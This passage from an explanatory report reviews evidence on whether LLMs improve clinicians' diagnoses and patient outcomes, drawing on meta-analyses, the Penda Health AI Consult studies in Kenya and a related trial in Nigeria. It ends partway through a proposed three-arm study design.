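Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. The combination scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

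When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. This hypothesis matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

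These averages are a poor predictor of results at any one hospital, because about 98% of the variation in the synergy results reflected differences between experiments rather than chance. Most of the tasks involved choosing from fixed options, and the losses were concentrated in those tasks (−0.27). For tasks where people produced open-ended content, the estimate was positive (0.19) but not clearly different from zero. Writing a ranked list of diagnoses in free text partly resembles both kinds of task.

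The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes LLMs. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted the numbers from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of the better of people alone or AI alone. The researchers' checks on the agents were small, but the pattern matches the earlier one in an almost entirely new set of studies. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, so most of them can't show whether adding people improved or worsened the AI's performance.

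Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the design of the experiments partly explains the lack of synergy. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't find out when the AI is reliable. Synergy was clearly negative (−0.31) when participants had explanations from the AI but no feedback. When they had both, it tended to be positive (0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

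No experiment randomly varied the feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, a physician who works through six vignettes in an hour without being told the correct diagnoses has little chance to learn how the model tends to answer. Using the model on the wards may not fix this, because doctors often find out late, or never, whether a diagnosis was right.

### How much does an LLM help doctors?

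Most of the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled did not involve doctors. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) looked only at physicians diagnosing with and without an LLM. Its first version covered 15 studies and 498 physicians and found an effect size (g) of 0.20. An update through June 2026 covers 42 studies with 101 effect sizes. It puts g at 0.22 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

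A g of 0.22 means that the average doctor with an LLM does better than about 59% of doctors without one, where 50% would mean no effect. The gain in percentage points depends on how much the scores vary. Goh and colleagues planned their trial around a standard deviation of 16.2 points on the reasoning rubric, which would make a g of 0.22 a gain of about 3.6 points. If the outcome is a single diagnosis, right or wrong, and doctors get 60% right, the standard deviation is 49 points and the same g is a gain of almost 11 points, which could be useful even though statisticians call a g of this size small.

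Tretow and colleagues found improvements with several models, including GPT-4 and AMIE, in general medicine and radiology, and among residents and fully qualified doctors. But the size of the benefit "varied substantially", and they consider the conditions for success unclear. The benefit also differed by specialty and model in the update. The narrow confidence interval describes the average over these studies, so a particular tool in a particular clinic could do much better or worse. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

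Yesil Science concludes that the bottleneck is now how doctors interact with the technology. The 0.22 figure can't support that conclusion, because it compares doctors only with other doctors. A small gain could mean doctors ignored good advice, or that the advice was not much better than their own judgement. In the ALLIANCE trial, for instance, physicians ended with the same top-1 accuracy as the system they consulted, so following it more closely would not have helped them overall.

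### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks:

- eliciting medically relevant information
- establishing a differential diagnosis
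- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They expect the gap to widen, because models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on AI may lose skills. They also think that a doctor supervising a better AI will probably make its results worse, and that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows by 2030.

epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarises their evidence, which includes Goh's trial and the 2024 meta-analysis. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians on a subset. In 159 simulated consultations, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%.

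The o3 and AMIE results compare AI with physicians who had no AI. The AI did better on those tasks, but the results don't show that a physician using it would have made its performance worse. The evidence for that claim comes from Goh's trial and the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis supports it as an average, but mainly with non-LLM systems and people who were not doctors. Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and the combination works best.

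They are also selective about old models. They dismiss *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which covered 83 studies, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. It found an overall accuracy of 52.1% for AI, and *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* reports that expert physicians did 15.8% better. It's reasonable to give an old model's failures little weight when judging a new one. But Goh's trial used GPT-4, with physicians who were mostly new to it, so its evidence on how doctors work with AI is just as dated.

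Two of the four authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a reason to look closely at which studies they count, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

Physicians' organisations have an interest too. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. His question is about patients' preferences, which matter but don't show which arrangement is more accurate.

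Sumant Ranji makes a stronger objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Many of the cited studies measure separate steps, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, often with simulated patients. Ranji argues from decades of work on healthcare quality that improving measurable steps does not necessarily improve care.

Average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they catch rare but very serious mistakes. Whether doctors do catch such mistakes has to be tested, and top-1 accuracy alone can't show it, because it counts a missed aortic dissection the same as a missed case of mild pericarditis.

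### Students who beat the model

In the rheumatology trial by Roemer and colleagues, students with ChatGPT-4o ranked the right diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 71.6% for the model alone. This is a counterexample to the claim that people with AI do worse than the AI alone whenever the AI is the stronger of the two. The students would have scored below the model if they had followed the 2024 pattern.

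However, the percentages fit 79 and 73 correct answers out of 102, and a difference of six could easily be due to chance. There were only three vignettes, so the students' advantage may come from a single disease that the model often misdiagnosed.

Whether assisted users outperform the AI alone also depends on the measure. The conference abstract *Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports that assisted students had the right diagnosis in their top five in 91.2% of cases, compared with 72.5% for the model alone. The students could add their own ideas to the model's, which probably helped. But another measure gave two points for a correct diagnosis and one for each plausible alternative. On that measure, the model scored a median of 5 per case and the students scored 4.

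The trial therefore shows that people who perform worse than a model on their own can at least match it when they use it, and may do better. It doesn't show that this generally happens, or that it would happen with a stronger model.

### Why a better model changes the answer

A clinician working with an AI does better than the AI alone only if the clinician corrects its errors more often than they reject its right answers. As the model improves, the clinician has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject.

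Take a clinician who is right in 60% of cases, keeps 80% of those right answers when the AI disagrees, and accepts 60% of the AI's valid corrections. If the clinician's errors and the AI's are independent, the results are:

| AI alone | Clinician with AI | Difference from the clinician alone | Difference from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.0% | +6.0 points | +6.0 points |
| 60% | 69.6% | +9.6 points | +9.6 points |
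| 75% | 75.0% | +15.0 points | 0 |
| 90% | 80.4% | +20.4 points | −9.6 points |

The clinician behaves the same way in every row. As the model improves, the clinician gains more from using it but falls behind the model alone. A report could therefore accurately describe growing benefits compared with the clinician alone, or growing losses compared with the AI alone. To match the 90% model while still rejecting 80% of its wrong advice, the clinician would have to accept about 87% of its corrections instead of 60%.

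Real clinicians may trust a better model more, which would narrow the gap. But the table shows why synergy with one model may not carry over to its successor. HeartAgent and the students' GPT-4o both made many errors that people could correct. Likewise, doctors have more to add in any specialty where AI is weaker.

### What "AI alone" leaves out

Clinicians have already collected and summarised the information in a vignette, so an AI that reads one isn't really working alone. Goh and colleagues therefore warn that their results do not justify using LLMs for diagnosis without physician oversight.

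For the invented patient with tearing chest pain, the strongest clue to the dissection is that his blood pressure is higher in one arm than in the other. An AI that reads this may well rank dissection first, but the finding is in the case only because somebody thought to measure both arms, probably because they already suspected a dissection. The AI then gets credit for a diagnosis that somebody had partly made before it saw the case.

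Clinical practice also involves visual and auditory cues that text-based tasks don't cover, as Narang (2026) notes in commenting on tests of an OpenAI model. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating even if nobody writes it down.

Models can gather some of the information themselves. MAI-DxO did this in Microsoft's study, but a program answered its requests from a complete, published case. Real patients forget, misunderstand and leave things out. epocrates describes the exchange of information between model and user as a known failure point in live encounters. AMIE's simulated consultations are closer to practice, though the people playing patients have a prepared story.

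Even a system that leads the whole diagnosis needs people for the physical work. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) tests DxDirector-7B, a model that runs the diagnosis and has physicians carry out the steps it can't. The researchers count how many requests the model makes and what share of them help the diagnosis. Reporting the physicians' effort alongside accuracy is fairer than reporting only a score labelled "AI alone".

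Prepared cases may also hide the clinician's main advantage over the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that synergy requires people and AI to be better at different parts of a task, and each part to go to whichever does it better. Only three of the experiments in their 2024 analysis assigned separate parts to the person and the AI in advance. In *AutoAnalysis*, an exploratory finding was that experiments with some division of labour showed more synergy. In a vignette study, the doctor and the AI both diagnose from the same text, and the doctor then chooses between their answers. In a clinic, the doctor could examine the patient and question the family while the AI ranked the possibilities, and the AI would have much less information without the doctor.

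## Do better diagnoses in a study lead to better care?

In a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, clinicians with an AI assistant recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, according to doctors who reviewed their notes. But their patients did not clearly do better, as treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which followed a larger study of the same tool in 2025.

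### From a better answer to a healthier patient

A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if it changes what the clinician decides, the decision changes the treatment, and the treatment improves the outcome. Any of these steps can fail. The doctor treating the invented patient with tearing chest pain may dismiss the AI's suggestion of aortic dissection. If the doctor accepts it, the hospital may have no surgeon who can operate. The patient may die even after the right operation.

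Some corrections to a diagnosis don't matter to the patient. A doctor who changes "common cold" to "viral sore throat" will still recommend rest and fluids, and the patient will recover either way.

Most of the studies discussed so far measure only the clinician's answer. Even in working clinics, many studies measure what clinicians do but not what happens to patients. The systematic review *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* included 11 studies, only five of which reported patient outcomes.

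### How AI Consult reads notes and raises alerts

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and treat patients themselves. Penda built its assistant, AI Consult, into the electronic record the officers already used.

Each time an officer finishes typing in a field, such as the main complaint, the test orders or the diagnosis, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. The model also receives instructions based on Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practice. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green means no concern, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

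Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

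### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report 39,849 visits, although the counts for the two groups add up to 39,579. Without knowing about the tool, a panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, on which a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

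The table covers the main period, from 1 March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | about 28% | about 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | about 35% | about 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
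| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic research group, warns that the unusually high baseline error rates and the non-standard measure of diagnostic error may have inflated these reductions. A high baseline does inflate the absolute numbers, such as the estimate that Penda could avoid treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year, but it doesn't by itself inflate a relative reduction of 13%. A bigger concern is that physicians who rated the same notes often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappa scores of only 0.22 to 0.29.

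Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The Devex opinion piece *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* warned against "premature celebration" in response to the publicity around the error reductions.

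### The randomised trial

The later trial measured patients' outcomes more thoroughly. Its statistician randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Randomising officers instead of patients kept officers from applying what they learned from the AI to unassisted patients, but it meant the analysis had to account for similarities among patients seen by the same officer. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis.

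Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Neither the callers nor the patients knew which group a patient was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently judged each possible failure from a summary that didn't identify the patient's group.

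There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients with AI and 94 among 4,654 without it, so the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours AI, but the interval includes 1, so the result is also compatible with no difference.

The overall failure rates can favor one group while the rates within each clinic favor the other, because the groups had different shares of their patients at each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's. Suppose treatment fails for 4% of unassisted patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B, and the AI cuts both rates by a quarter, to 3% and 0.75%. If 60% of the AI group's patients and 30% of the control group's are at clinic A, and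 the rest are at clinic B, the overall failure rate is higher with AI (2.1%) than without it (1.9%), even though the AI lowers the rate at both clinics.

Agweyu and colleagues don't report failure rates by clinic, so readers can't check whether this happened. The adjusted estimate favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

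Michigan Public reports an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures, which was not statistically significant. The absolute estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more.

Other measures of care were mixed:

| Measure | Better if | Odds ratio with AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' rating of the diagnosis | higher | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
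| Reviewers' rating of the treatment plan | higher | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Reviewers' rating of the notes' completeness | higher | 1.68 (1.24 to 2.27) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | higher | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Starting treatment for newly found high blood pressure | higher | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Referring malnourished children to a nutritionist | higher | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |
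| Hospitalisation or death | lower | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group went to hospital or died, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. The researchers call the tool safe but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms or to establish that the two groups were equally safe.

Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). The tool may therefore pay for itself, although these figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

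### Was the trial too small?

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, as planned, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. The more serious problem was their assumption that AI advice could prevent half of all failures.

A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would still be worthwhile at 4 cents a patient. Detecting it would take roughly 36,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about clustering and dropout. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. That figure probably refers to hospitalisation and death, since the trial paper gives a figure of over 100,000 for such rare events.

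Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may barely change outcomes among such patients. If half of all treatment failures result from treatment errors, and the AI prevents 13% of those errors, as in the 2025 study, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.87%, or about one fewer failure for every 770 patients. Detecting that difference would take more than half a million patients.

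By that reasoning, a true reduction of 23% would be surprisingly large, but it could happen if the AI is best at preventing the most serious errors. In the 2025 study, diagnostic errors fell by 31.5% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis, about twice the overall reduction.

Fourteen days is also too short to capture some benefits. The infant with the heart defect may gain years of life from an early referral, but he might not have counted as a treatment failure if Njeri had diagnosed a cold and sent him home. Treating high blood pressure also has a delayed benefit, since it prevents strokes years later.

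### Did clinicians ignore the alerts?

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by an overlapping team, examined 1,469 records from an earlier version of AI Consult that worked only when the officer clicked a button. The AI's advice matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62%.

Automatic alerts did not solve the problem at first. Early in the 2025 rollout, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then coached its officers, told them how they compared with colleagues and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20% among officers who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who could not. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% before this campaign and 12.7% after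 it began.

In the early weeks of the study, an infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts, some recommending oxygen, but Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the officer saw them.

The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. Reviewers examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed 19.5% of the advice fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the remaining 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the reviewers thought the officers' choice about whether to follow the advice was unjustified.

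Better use of the alerts might therefore have produced a larger benefit. But ignored alerts can't explain why ratings improved and outcomes did not, because the same officers ignored the same alerts in the work that received the better ratings.

The control officers may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial began. The earlier rollout ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial started four days later in the same clinic network. During the rollout, the share of AI-group visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that officers had begun to avoid common mistakes. If the trial's randomisation ignored the earlier groups, about half of its control officers could have already used AI Consult for 11 weeks. That would have reduced the difference between the trial's two groups.

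### Do better notes mean better care?

Agweyu and colleagues see "strong evidence" that the AI improved both documentation and care. But the evidence on care comes largely from notes, which AI Consult checks, and officers could copy its suggestions straight into the record. In the 2025 study, notes in the AI group were about 600 characters long by the end, compared with 490 in the other group. The longer notes may reflect more careful consultations, or the same kind of consultation recorded more fully.

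Language models that rated the 2025 notes found larger improvements than the physicians did. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that officers may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate highly.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the value of such ratings at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after reading an LLM's comments. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient without using either plan. Later, the physician rated both plans without being told which was revised.

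The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had seen the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Academic doctors who had only the written records found a larger benefit from the AI than the physicians did. They reviewed 59 of the cases, chosen because the physicians had rated the original plan as very harmful or the two plans as very different. The AI reduced the share of plans with errors by 15.8 percentage points according to the academics' ratings, and by 3.6 points according to the physicians' ratings of the same patients. With so few patients, the physicians' figure is compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction to a 6-point increase, so part of the disagreement may be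 due to chance.

It is also unclear whether the academics or the physicians were right. Much of their disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the AI often recommended more care. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, while the physicians may have known that a patient had come in for a different problem or was unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

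Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on anyone's opinion. After reading the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They added 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests, and one of each was positive. The AI did not significantly improve detection or the choice of treatment for any of the three conditions.

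This study did not measure patients' recovery, and the health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers. Still, it shows that experts can prefer the AI-assisted notes even when doctors who know the patients see little improvement. Similarly, reviewers in the Kenyan trial preferred the assisted treatment plans, but antibiotic use and treatment for high blood pressure showed no clear improvement.

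Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. In the 2025 study, 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medicines sought further care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received inappropriate ones. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic they did not need and gone elsewhere when the officer refused. If so, counting visits elsewhere as failures would make good prescribing look worse.

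Mateen calls the trial's findings "reassuring but also sobering". Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon and AI researcher in Nairobi who was not involved, is more worried about bad advice and told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm. AI Consult improved what officers wrote. It may also have slightly reduced treatment failures, but the trial was too small to tell.

### What experiments on stored records miss

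Studies that test clinicians on stored records, as the HeartAgent study did, may understate what an AI can do for patients because researchers can't observe history-taking or examination. AI Consult had its largest effect on those steps in 2025, with errors falling by 32%. In Njeri's case, the alert prompted her to listen to the infant's heart, which she couldn't have done with a stored record, and the examination produced a new finding.

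They can also overstate it, because the AI receives a fuller record than a busy clinician would write. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the health workers' descriptions of symptoms and findings with the physicians' own. The AI's test suggestions moved closer to the physicians' plans, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the care plan further from the physician's.

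Diagnostic experiments can also miss the effect of AI on workload. Median visits in the 2025 study lasted 16.4 minutes with AI and 13.0 without. At that pace, an officer seeing patients one after another for eight hours would see about 29 a day with AI and 37 without. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time may not be inevitable. An experiment that presents one case at a time, with no patients waiting, can't show whether clinicians would read the AI's advice in a busy clinic.

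A study of stored records can't show harm either, since nobody receives the treatment. Even in a working clinic, harm is easy to miss. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the 2025 study and attributed none of the incidents to the AI's advice. But when physicians checked the 1,469 records from the earlier version, they found harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of the harmful recommendations had reached the final notes. The AI had also helped officers fully remove a risk from their own notes in 118 visits. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how serious each case was and what happened to the patient, which the notes alone can't establish.

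## How should a study be designed to separate these effects?

A study can separate these effects by having every clinician review each case twice and randomly assigning the help they get on the second review. The protocol below applies this design to iterative review, using stored hospital records. It would need roughly 200 to 340 clinicians to reliably detect a gain of 10 percentage points, compared with the 82 in ALLIANCE.

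### Three kinds of second look

Each clinician reads four records and writes up to three ranked diagnoses for each, using ordinary references but no AI. The software locks these first answers and only then reveals which of three arms the clinician is in. The clinician returns to the same four records and keeps or changes each answer.

| Arm | What the clinician has during the second look |
|---|---|
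| A | The record and the usual resources |
| B | The same, plus one written analysis from the agent, with no chance to reply |
| C | The same, plus that analysis and free dialogue with the agent |

The agent also diagnoses every record by itself. The study includes Arm A because physicians in ALLIANCE who searched again without AI improved as much as those who used it.

The final answers give three differences:

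- B − A is the effect of reading the agent's analysis, beyond that of a second look.
- C − B is the effect of being able to question and correct the agent.
- C − A is the effect of the whole package, and equals the sum of the other two.

Suppose clinicians in every arm get 55% of cases right at first, and then 60% in arm A, 68% in arm B and 71% in arm C. A before-and-after study of arm C alone would find a gain of 16 percentage points. Comparing the three arms shows that 5 of those points came from the second look, 8 from the analysis and 3 from the dialogue. If the agent scored 75% by itself, the clinicians in arm C would be 4 points behind it.

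Clinicians learn which arm they are in only after giving their first answers, so that this knowledge can't affect those answers. In the nephrology trial, physicians who knew AI help was coming gave weaker first answers than the control group. Some clinicians in this design may still hold back at first because they know they will see each case again, but this will affect all three arms equally.

Some clinicians in arm C will never type a question, as happened with a third of the AI-second group in the trial by Everett and colleagues. The analysis should still count them in arm C, because moving them to arm B would undo the randomisation. C − B therefore measures the effect of offering dialogue, which is also what a hospital would do if it bought the system.

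Because clinicians must lock in a first answer before seeing the agent's analysis, this design only tests AI-second workflows, and people who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept good advice. To study an AI-first workflow, researchers would need a fourth arm in which clinicians see the analysis from the start.

### Records the agent has not already seen

Researchers should draw the records at random from all eligible admissions in a set period, before anyone runs the agent on them. Otherwise somebody can favour cases on which the agent does well, even unintentionally. Researchers can limit how many records share a common diagnosis, but a sample with many rare diseases will give lower scores than ordinary practice would. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such products,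 accepts similar compromises in imaging studies, which aim to isolate the effect of the AI aid rather than measure how accurate clinicians are in real life.

Some test cases may also have been in the model's training data. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* raises this problem for LLMs in general, because they are trained on so much openly available text. If an agent has memorised 30 of 100 cases and gets 60% of the others right, it will score 72% on the whole set, and its advice to clinicians in arms B and C will also look 12 percentage points better.

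The safest way to avoid testing a model on cases from its training data is to use unpublished records of patients discharged after the model's training cutoff. Researchers can also give the model the first half of a record and check whether it reproduces the second half almost word for word. As a second check, they can change details irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as the patient's job or the order of the findings, and see whether accuracy falls. If the model fails either check, the case was probably in its training data, but passing both doesn't rule that out.

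An agent with search tools can find a test case during the study even if the model never trained on it. The software should block any source that contains the test records and log every page the agent opens. Clinicians in all arms need a restricted browser that blocks AI-written search summaries but allows textbooks and guidelines.

### Keeping everything else the same

The clinicians and the agent should work from identical files, cut off at the same point in the patient's stay. If the agent reads the ECG and the clinicians see only the notes, B − A will include the value of the ECG.

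An LLM can give different answers to the same input, so researchers could run the agent ten times on each record, without showing it any clinician's answer, and pick one of the ten outputs at random. Everyone in arms B and C who reads that record would start from this output. The score for the agent alone would be the average over all ten runs. Picking the best output instead would make the agent look more accurate than it would be in practice.

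The model must not change during the study. A company may update a hosted model without telling users, so researchers should request a dated version, store its name and settings with every reply, and rerun a few fixed test cases each week. The model will probably be out of date by the time the study is published, but the clinicians' first answers will still be useful. Researchers can run a newer model on the same records and count how often it is right where clinicians were wrong, though this won't show how clinicians would respond to its advice.

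All clinicians, including those later assigned to arm A, should practise with the agent before they give their first answers. The FDA paper recommends training readers so that they don't learn to use the device during the study. Practice cases should include some that the agent gets wrong, with the correct diagnosis revealed afterwards.

Every arm gets the same time limit for the second look, and the software records how much time each clinician uses. AI can shorten the work, as in ALLIANCE, or lengthen it, as in the student trial by Roemer and colleagues. In arm C, the software also saves the full conversation and the agent's ranked list after every turn.

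The panel that sets the reference diagnoses should have no other role in the study. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes the use of independent experts, separate from the readers, as common in device studies. The panel should finish its work before it sees any answer from the agent or the clinicians. Separate graders should then mark the first and final answers from all three arms, mixed together in random order and written in the same short format.

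### One main outcome, registered in advance

The researchers should register one main outcome before recruiting participants. For this protocol, it could be the difference in top-1 accuracy between arms C and A, in percentage points, with one mark per case. Stating the unit and the scoring rule would avoid the ambiguity in the HeartAgent paper, whose readers can't tell whether its 12.3% gain means 8 points or 12.

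Testing all three differences would create three chances of a false positive. Testing them in a fixed order avoids this. The researchers test C − A first, B − A only if C − A is statistically significant, and C − B only if B − A is also significant. If the agent has no effect at all, the risk of any false positive stays at 5%, because the later tests are run only if the first has already produced a false positive. The researchers should report all three estimates with their confidence intervals, wherever the testing stops.

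Clinicians' opinions of the tool make a poor main outcome. MedPage Today reports that over 80% of the ALLIANCE physicians who used Prof. Valmed said they would use it again, though they were no more accurate than the control group. Only 36% found it easy to fix mistakes when using the system, a question worth including in a study of dialogue.

The correction and misleading rates belong among the secondary outcomes, and the protocol already records the three answers needed to calculate them.

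### A version with pairs

If researchers need a consensus baseline, for example because the agent is meant for meetings where specialists decide together, they can put pairs of clinicians in every arm. The software matches clinicians at random, and each writes first answers separately. The software then reveals the pair's arm, and the two agree on one final list per record under a rule the researchers set in advance.

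Pairs in arm A discuss the case without the agent, so their answers are the consensus baseline, and C − A measures what iterative review adds to a pair. The improvement from first to final answers within arm A includes the effects of both a second look and the discussion.

A pair gives one answer, so this version needs twice as many people for about the same precision. It also can't show whether one clinician with the agent does as well as two without it. To test that, researchers need to include both single clinicians and pairs in the same study and compare single clinicians in arm C with pairs in arm A.

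A study could also test whether the agent adds less to a pair than to a single clinician, but this takes four times as many teams as estimating the agent's overall effect with the same precision. The test subtracts the agent's effect for pairs from its effect for single clinicians. Each of these effects is estimated from half of the teams, so it has twice the variance it would have with all of them, and subtracting one from the other adds their variances.

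### Why 280 answers count as 175

If 70 clinicians in one arm each diagnose four records, the arm has 280 answers. These contain less information than answers from 280 different people, because each clinician's skill affects all four of their answers.

The intraclass correlation measures how alike one clinician's answers are. At 0, knowing how a clinician did on one case says nothing about the next, and four answers count as four. At 1, each clinician gets either every case right or every case wrong, and four answers count as one. For values in between, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect:

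design effect = 1 + (cases per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

With four cases and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 280 answers carry about as much information as 175 independent ones. Ignoring this would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

Answers also cluster by case, because almost all doctors will recognise a textbook heart attack and miss some rare diseases. If a study uses only six vignettes, recruiting more doctors won't show how the result would change if the vignettes were six different ones.

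A mixed model handles both kinds of clustering at once. It estimates the chance of a correct answer from a sum of parts:

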